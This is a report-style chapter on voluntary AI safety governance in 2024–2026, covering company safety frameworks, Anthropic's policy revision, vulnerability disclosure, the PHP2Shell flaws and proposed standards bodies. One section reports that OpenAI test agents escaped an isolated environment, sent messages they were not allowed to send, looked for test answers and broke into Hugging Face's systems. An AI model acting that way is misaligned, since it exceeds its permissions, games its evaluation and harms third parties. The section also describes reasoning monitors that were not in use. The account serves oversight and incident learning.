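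### The frameworks promised at Seoul

One promise was specific enough to check without a long questionnaire. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would set out how the company would measure and control severe risks from its models. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, each company had to state which risks it would consider intolerable and promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

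Four more companies joined the original 16 before the deadline. About a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20, including a draft from xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Ten of the original 16 signatories had a framework that METR counted.

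That is a fairly good result for a promise without penalties, and it probably happened faster than legislation would have. But the stragglers had little reason to catch up. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund still counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published full frameworks by June 2026, more than two years after promising to.

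Counting documents also doesn't show whether the frameworks restrain companies. The institute found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

### When a company rewrites its promise

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy used "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before going further. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

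Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table follows Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No general promise to pause |
| Stopping governments from stealing weights | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
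| AI that automates AI research | A case for safety once a model could replace a junior researcher | A higher threshold, with the case for safety now only recommended |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reports on risk | Mainly on individual models | Every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

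Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. The revision weakened its promises about later, more dangerous models.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time they finished. Some of the future safeguards looked impossible for one company to build, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

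The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. This is close to the weakest-link version of the five-developer game, in which one careless rival makes caution pointless.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes two situations in which the company would still delay a highly capable model. In the first, it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, and it would delay until it could do the same. Neither situation covers a close race with one careless rival. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations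 but does not commit to it. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Independent evaluators with access to several companies could reduce this problem.

The critics' main complaint was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had already written in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In the discussion of that piece on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitments as depending on other companies, and called the change "massive".

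Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote to Anthropic's old policy. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 it let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still believed that the pledge to pause was binding, and because Anthropic did not correct them, it got credit for a firmer promise than it had made.

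Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, because they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it was unlikely to honour. They also value the new reports, which explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead with a model. However, they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. The Future of Life Institute found weakened pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which is consistent with that fear but doesn't show that those companies were following Anthropic.

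They add that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive seems to accept that collective action is the obstacle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

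### Companies as their own judges

Smaller revisions raise a similar problem, because the company that had to meet the rules also decided to relax them. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it first applied one of its security standards to a model, the company narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and they may be good ones.

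Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this is the basic flaw in voluntary commitments: companies define safety, test whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. Rost rated six systems of oversight on six requirements from political theory. The voluntary commitments failed on four:

- **Legitimacy:** no public or legislature authorised them.
- **Accountability:** no outside body can demand an explanation and impose consequences.
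- **Non-domination:** people affected by a release have no way to challenge it.
- **Resilience:** nothing takes over if a company's internal safety work collapses.

Among the other five systems, which included the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices, the only failing grade went to Britain's AISI, because it cannot force a developer to change or withhold a model.

These are one person's ratings, and Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. AISI and METR have tested companies' models and published results, so Rost goes too far in describing self-reporting without outside verification as the only form of accountability. Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review of the company's compliance about once a year. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has also been able to demand an outside review of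 a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

These changes add outside scrutiny, but the company still makes the decisions. The annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its models were safe enough. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally have the final say on the risk assessment and the plans that depend on it. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the argument for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

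### Whether publicity has moved anyone

The transparency index is the best-documented example of publicity working. After companies scored low in 2023, the researchers asked them to submit reports for the next edition and discussed the results with them over several months. Every company assessed in both years published something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of this information was minor, such as confirmation that a company had not paid people to create training data. But several companies revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their main models.

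These gains took little effort from the companies, and some did not last. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, then left all three out in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all ranked in the middle. They suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, an index gives well-known companies little reason to improve once they reach the middle.

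Outside comments have also led Anthropic to reword its safety policy. After readers pointed out unclear passages in version 3.0, the company clarified its threshold for automated AI research and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic said that neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance.

Neither case involves a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard because of a bad score. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the safety index in 2026 after publishing a more detailed framework. But the Future of Life Institute observed that Meta and four other companies had published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so the companies may have been responding more to the law than to their grades.

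## Case reports: sharing security flaws and incidents

A company gives up little by reporting a flaw in open-source code, and it usually gains from the repair because it runs the same code. Programmers have exchanged such reports for decades. In 2026 AI made this exchange much faster, and companies began to discuss a similar system for accidents involving AI agents.

### How coordinated disclosure works

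Someone who finds a security flaw could publish it at once, but that would warn attackers as well as users. If they keep quiet, the flaw stays open until someone less scrupulous finds it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, in which the finder tells the people who can fix the flaw before telling the public. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder sends the software's maintainers a private report, ideally with a short program that proves the flaw is real.
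2. The maintainers reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and agree a publication date with the finder. Many finders allow 90 days.
3. The maintainers write and test a fix in private. They also reserve a CVE number, a standard identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
4. Shortly before the date, they may share the fix with companies that distribute the software. These companies agree to an embargo, a promise to release nothing early.
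5. On the day, the maintainers publish the fix and a description of the flaw, and the distributors send out their updates.
6. Users install the update while attackers compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong.

The worst penalty for breaking an embargo is usually exclusion from the next one. The system still works fairly well, because nearly everyone involved wants users to have the fix before attackers learn about the flaw.

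### More reports than maintainers can read

AI has made security flaws easier to find, but people still do much of the work that follows, such as checking and fixing them. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found and validated more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. If each flaw took four hours to check and fix, 500 of them would take one maintainer a full working year.

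Several companies may also scan the same popular program, so a maintainer can receive five descriptions of one flaw in a week (Akrites initiative website, quoted in Openwall, 2026). The maintainer has to read all five to find out that they match. Other reports are incomplete or hard to verify, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites to Improve Open Source Vulnerability Response*.

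The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which took over the mission of the fund set up after Heartbleed, publishes security guides and free tools for maintainers. A sister fund, Alpha-Omega, pays for audits and places security experts in important projects. Both belong to the Linux Foundation, which in March 2026 announced $12.5 million in grants for the two to manage. The money comes from five corporate groups: Anthropic, AWS, OpenAI, Google (including Google DeepMind) and Microsoft (including GitHub).

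The sum is roughly three times what the founding companies pledged after Heartbleed, but the task has grown too. Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, spoke of bringing AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects. Split among 100,000 projects, the money would come to $125 each, so the fund still has to guess which ones matter most. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said that grants alone would not solve the problem. He valued OpenSSF more for having people who could help maintainers sort through the reports.

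The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June to try to organise that help. Its roughly 20 founding backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and several security companies. Alpha-Omega provides the seed money. A shared response team is meant to receive reports about critical software, handle them in confidence and follow one standard disclosure process. According to SecurityBrief, fixes go back to each project through its maintainers' own procedures.

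If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as the "maintainer of last resort". Openwall stressed that this applies only to abandoned software. That limit is important for volunteers who might fear a corporate takeover of their projects.

The design suits the problem because one competent team can serve every user, and when five companies find the same flaw, pooling their scans saves the maintainer from reading four duplicate reports. A fair test of Akrites would be how many duplicates it merges and how quickly its fixes reach users, since a long list of backers shows neither.

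### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In 2024, security researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. But Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, admitted it had known of one serious flaw since 2024 and stalled for months. Both accounts can be true, because a bug that looks harmless is easy to put off, especially for a project with one full-time employee (Tom's Hardware, *Lack of staff and funding*).

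In 2026 the foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI security programme, and the security company Calif began an audit. Soon afterwards Calif asked for an urgent meeting with Volker Dusch, who works on AI security for the foundation, according to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. With some help from AI, Calif had built a working attack using flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. A stranger could use them to run programs on someone else's server without a password.

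The foundation planned to publish the fixes on 21 October at 2 pm GMT. The day before, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the two flaws' identifiers. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the post gave the wrong release date and a severity of 10 out of 10, while PHP's team rated the flaws 9.2. The user also claimed that the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5, which gave attackers a hint about where to look.

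PHP's security team confirmed the schedule and said it would release the fixes sooner if details of the flaws came out or attacks began. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to get ready. CERT-EU suggested taking servers off the public internet if their owners could not update them immediately.

One distributor, Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, shipped the fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks already under way justified the early release. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argued that those reports did not withstand scrutiny and that the decision was wrong. But in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dated the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before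 the official release.

Chainguard had a reasonable case for releasing its fix early if attackers already knew about the flaw, because secrecy was then mainly keeping the information from defenders. Otherwise, the early release protected Chainguard's own customers but gave attackers a chance to study the fix before everyone else had it. No one had the authority to settle the question in time. Chainguard acted on its own judgement even though it had publicly supported coordinated disclosure as a founding backer of Akrites.

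Accounts differ on how much damage was done. Arghire reported that mass attacks began soon after the fixes came out, but on 30 October Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacked websites. In early November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers". An unsigned threat bulletin from OffSeq listed confirmed attacks, including some on Palo Alto Networks devices, and estimated that millions of servers were still vulnerable. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

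Some attackers probably succeeded, but the collapse many people feared did not happen. It is hard to know how much the warnings helped, because the flaws may have been harder to exploit at scale than they first appeared.

The two-year delay before the leak discredited the system more than the leak itself did. By the time of the leak, the fixes were nearly ready and the authorities could warn people within hours. In 2024 the project had a report but too few people to act on it, although a large share of the world's websites depended on its code. The foundation has now asked the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security, but money would not fix the last step of disclosure, which is getting the fixes installed. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The foundation also issued fixes for three versions it no longer supported, but it cannot make anyone install them.

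### The Hugging Face breach

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a person finds a flaw and decides whom to tell, but in July 2026 AI agents found several flaws and exploited them.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send, and looked for the answers to the test. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, which they guessed might hold the answers. Most of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

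Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when the language model it uses to sort security alerts flagged it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached some internal data sets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models that people download from its platform. It knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose agent it was.

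An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have published if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

OpenAI could have found out much sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, states that one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the server, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have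 alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as describing a failure to act on several warnings.

In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI released its full technical report a month later. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of why the models had behaved this way. No public rule required OpenAI to bring them in, but because it did, outsiders learned more than they would from most corporate breaches.

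Both companies changed their practices:

- **Hugging Face** closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, so it now alerts staff to serious signs within minutes on any day of the week.
- **OpenAI** shut down the prototype, reported the flaws its agents had exploited in another company's software to that company, and built stricter barriers around its tests. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, was still on hold.

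The investigation also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial providers' closed models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that federal testers had found willing to help develop cyberattacks. The model helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Because it ran on Hugging Face's own computers, the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

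Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. OpenAI has since admitted the company to a trusted-access programme for security work, which removes one obstacle. Other companies would need approval before an emergency, and would still be sending sensitive logs to an outside provider.

### Nvidia's alliance and its absentees

On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools for AI. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents it as building on Akrites and OpenSSF. The alliance started with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Its members include Cisco, the security company CrowdStrike, the software company Red Hat and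 Hugging Face. On 14 September the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance had joined the foundation.

Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing at the launch. All three help fund Akrites and the March grants, so they do not object to cooperation in general. However, the alliance also promotes a view about how companies should release AI. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI" and argues that they spread competition to chips, applications and services.

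The alliance is a poor source of neutral advice on whether a developer should withhold a model's weights. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains when many companies train and run their own models, and Hugging Face gains when people share models. The conclusions they draw from their experience may still be right, and the breach gave Hugging Face a good reason to want a capable model on its own machines. The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation should make it harder for Nvidia to control, but it does not change the other members' interests.

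### The proposed findings exchange

The alliance's main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting accidents and near misses. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would open SAFE to AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers. Government agencies could observe SAFE but not control it.

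Members would report an AI system that enters another organisation's computers without permission or exposes confidential information. They would also report one that keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so. Certain near misses count too. A member could not stay silent because nobody meant any harm, or because the agent believed it was in a simulation. The draft sets these deadlines:

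| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary facts, where security and legal limits allow |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Members would also keep evidence such as the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and model configurations that anyone could reuse. The exchange's stated purpose is learning, and it would not assign blame or enforce anything.

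OpenAI's response to the July breach gives a rough idea of how much SAFE would change. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on Monday 20 July, so its confidential report would have been due that Friday and its preliminary facts by 19 August. It met both dates in substance by publishing its first findings on 21 July. The exchange might have been more useful in late May, if OpenAI had reported the first escapes as near misses and another member had recognised the danger. But the staff who saw those escapes did not get the message to the right people at OpenAI, so a duty to report might not have produced a report.

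SAFE's drafters modeled it on a system run by NASA that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes in confidence. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* attributes the aviation system's success to three protections that SAFE lacks. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, holds the reports, NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator waives penalties for qualifying reports. Without these protections, a company that tells SAFE about a break-in could be creating evidence for a lawsuit. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. His claim is less convincing for companies that already have an embarrassing incident to report.

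The AI Incident Database, a public website that opened in 2020, avoids the problem by relying mostly on news stories.

| | AI Incident Database | SAFE, as drafted | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Member organisations and researchers | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff |
| Main subject | Harm or near harm from any kind of AI | Security failures involving AI agents | Unsafe events short of an accident |
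| Who can read a report | Everyone | SAFE, until the member publishes its findings | NASA, which publishes versions without names |
| Legal protection | None | None | Waived penalties for many unintentional violations |

Anyone can check an entry in the public database against its sources, and a company cannot keep its failures out by refusing to join. But journalists seldom hear of near misses, and news stories rarely contain the technical records that explain them. SAFE could fill that gap. Combining its reports with the public database would be difficult, because experts do not agree on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, though its own working definition includes near misses.

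SAFE's biggest gap is in who is likely to join. Cybersecurity Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, although both companies' models had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The other members would probably learn the most from these two companies' records.

### Promises and results

The PHP fixes are the clearest result from voluntary bodies in this field in 2026. They came from an audit under one AI company's programme and a foundation with hardly any staff. The larger coalitions have so far mostly offered money, procedures and members, and the alliance's website still presents SAFE as a request for comments. None of these efforts was a year old in December, so it is too early to call them failures or to count them as protection.

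Sponsors' interests have both helped and hindered. AI developers, banks and cloud companies all run open-source code and lose money when it breaks. The AI developers also sell the models that find the flaws. OpenAI encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models in the same statement in which it admitted the July breach. These interests give the developers a reason to pay for faster repairs, but much less reason to pay for research into whether such models should be so widely available.

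A company can back all of these schemes without delaying a model or withholding its weights. That is probably one reason they attracted so many members so quickly.

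## The AI companies' plans for their own standards body

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body. Its members would have to accept common rules and let someone else check whether they followed them, which is more than the security coalitions require. AI companies had already formed two groups to promote responsible development, but neither had that kind of authority over its members.

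### Two earlier clubs

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. They also invited universities, charities and civil-rights groups to join, so that companies would hear from people outside the industry.

The Partnership mostly produces advice. In 2019 it published ten requirements for the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that existing tools met few of them. It also launched the AI Incident Database. In 2023 it published guidance advising developers of the most advanced large models to begin with staged or restricted access. Members were free to ignore this. In July 2024 Meta (formerly Facebook) published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable models available at the time.

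Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It had seen no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its members included companies that sold the technology. This was one member's judgment, and other charities stayed, but the Partnership could not make companies act on what the charities told them.

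The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, avoided such disagreements by admitting only frontier developers. The forum and several philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 it published technical reports on how developers can set danger thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports are a useful starting point for smaller companies, but each member decides which of the practices to adopt.

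In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break in, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement does not require any member to hold back a model. A member gains from the exchange even if it never changes its release plans, because it can use what it learns about a new attack to protect its own products.

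### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful standards body, led by the United States and paid for by AI companies. It would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is "probably only a few short years away".

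His proposal is based on FINRA, the private regulator that oversees American stockbrokers and is itself supervised by a federal agency. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that companies would submit AI models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to offer their models in the United States.

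That last step would solve a problem that caused the club of five developers to fail, which was that a member could resign and lose only a label. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer that resigned would lose access to the American market. Only the government can deny that access, so the plan depends on federal support.

For a while that support seemed possible. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

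### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies continued their work without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had been talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

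Later that month, people familiar with the plan told The Information that the three companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives. By early December they had apparently not announced a launch.

Stan writes that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could be valuable because a developer can currently hire any evaluator and call the result independent. But the reports do not make clear what the authority could do to a company that failed an audit, who would fund the authority, or whether developers other than the three founders would have a vote.

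Without the government, the authority would lose the strongest part of Hassabis's plan, the power to keep uncertified models off the market. It could still set a useful standard for companies that want to be careful, and large customers could insist on certified models.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, two members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The document is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

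The two-page text calls for each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. The descriptions below follow the wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Mascellino's (2026) account, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

| Layer | What the company promises | What it can decide for itself |
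|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Which tests to run and what result is acceptable |
| Internal checking team | Give a team the power to ensure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How independent the team is from the people building the model |
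| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent organisation assess whether the controls work as intended | Which organisation, how much it sees and whether to publish its findings |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from all these teams and ensure that problems are fixed | What would justify stopping a release |

The third layer is the most important addition, because many earlier promises left companies to check themselves. But the auditor only has to assess whether the controls operate "as intended". A company that intends to run only one weak test for biological risks can pass the audit by running it correctly. Financial auditors have a firmer basis, since they compare a company's accounts with a standard that the company did not write.

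The fourth layer could give worried employees a way around their managers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the board safety committee that OpenAI has had since 2024 did not prevent the breach. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors who blocked one of his decisions could lose their seats.

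The first layer is also hard to apply to open-weight models after release, because a developer cannot monitor other people's copies. Nvidia and Meta have both published such models.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but neither he nor the companies announced any way to enforce it. He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the third layer depends on outsiders doing so. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive customers and so might pursue one that publicly broke its promise.

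The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Zuckerberg described the Commitment as a start. If all six companies named their auditors and published at least a summary of the findings, that would be a first sign of progress. Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly does this.

### Paris and Dumfries House

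Two more pledges followed before the end of the year. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron, and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the pledge lacked enforcement power.

The Dumfries House Principles came out on 4 December. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed. The ten principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for companies to be careful with the most advanced AI, and for society to share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred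 AI* (2026) adds that humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

It is not entirely clear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls the companies signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants who contributed. The foundation also says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

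The principles would be very hard to score the way Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments of 2023. A researcher can check whether a company hired an outside auditor, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the company had been prudent. The principles may still help an employee or shareholder challenge a decision. They also bring companies into a discussion about work, education and the environment, which the Joint Commitment largely leaves out.

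### The case for private standards

The simplest argument for a private body is that it can start now. The companies know how their models work, already employ many of the people who can test them, and do not need 60 votes in the Senate. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

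Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a more detailed defence in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and that a new AI regulator would too. The same would be true of a FINRA for AI that reported to a Treasury official, so Gadinis wants independent standards and auditors instead.

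Gadinis also thinks companies have built more than their critics admit. Microsoft has reviewed over 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, and in one it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. METR spent a month in the spring of 2026 examining unreleased models at four developers. Gadinis thinks the EU largely copied its AI Act from systems that companies already had. But companies cannot prove to outsiders on their own that they followed their procedures.

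His model is the body that sets international accounting standards. Professional accounting bodies founded it as a committee in London in 1973 and ran it themselves for decades. The SEC, the US financial regulator, refused to recognise the standards unless this changed. In 2001 the board that wrote the standards became independent of the industry that paid for it, and its members worked full-time and gave up their positions at accounting firms. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

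This is a good precedent for letting private experts write the rules, but a weaker one for leaving the government out, because the SEC's refusal pushed the club to reform and companies follow accounting standards largely because the law requires it. The reform also took 28 years. American accountants also oversaw their own auditors until the fraud at the energy company Enron led Congress to create a separate board in 2002 to inspect audit firms.

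A private AI standard could gain legal force faster if a state adopted it. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Gadinis notes that the state had just registered inspectors who still lacked a common standard. The Standards Authority could write one, but if the three founders wrote it alone, California would be adopting rules that the inspected companies had chosen.

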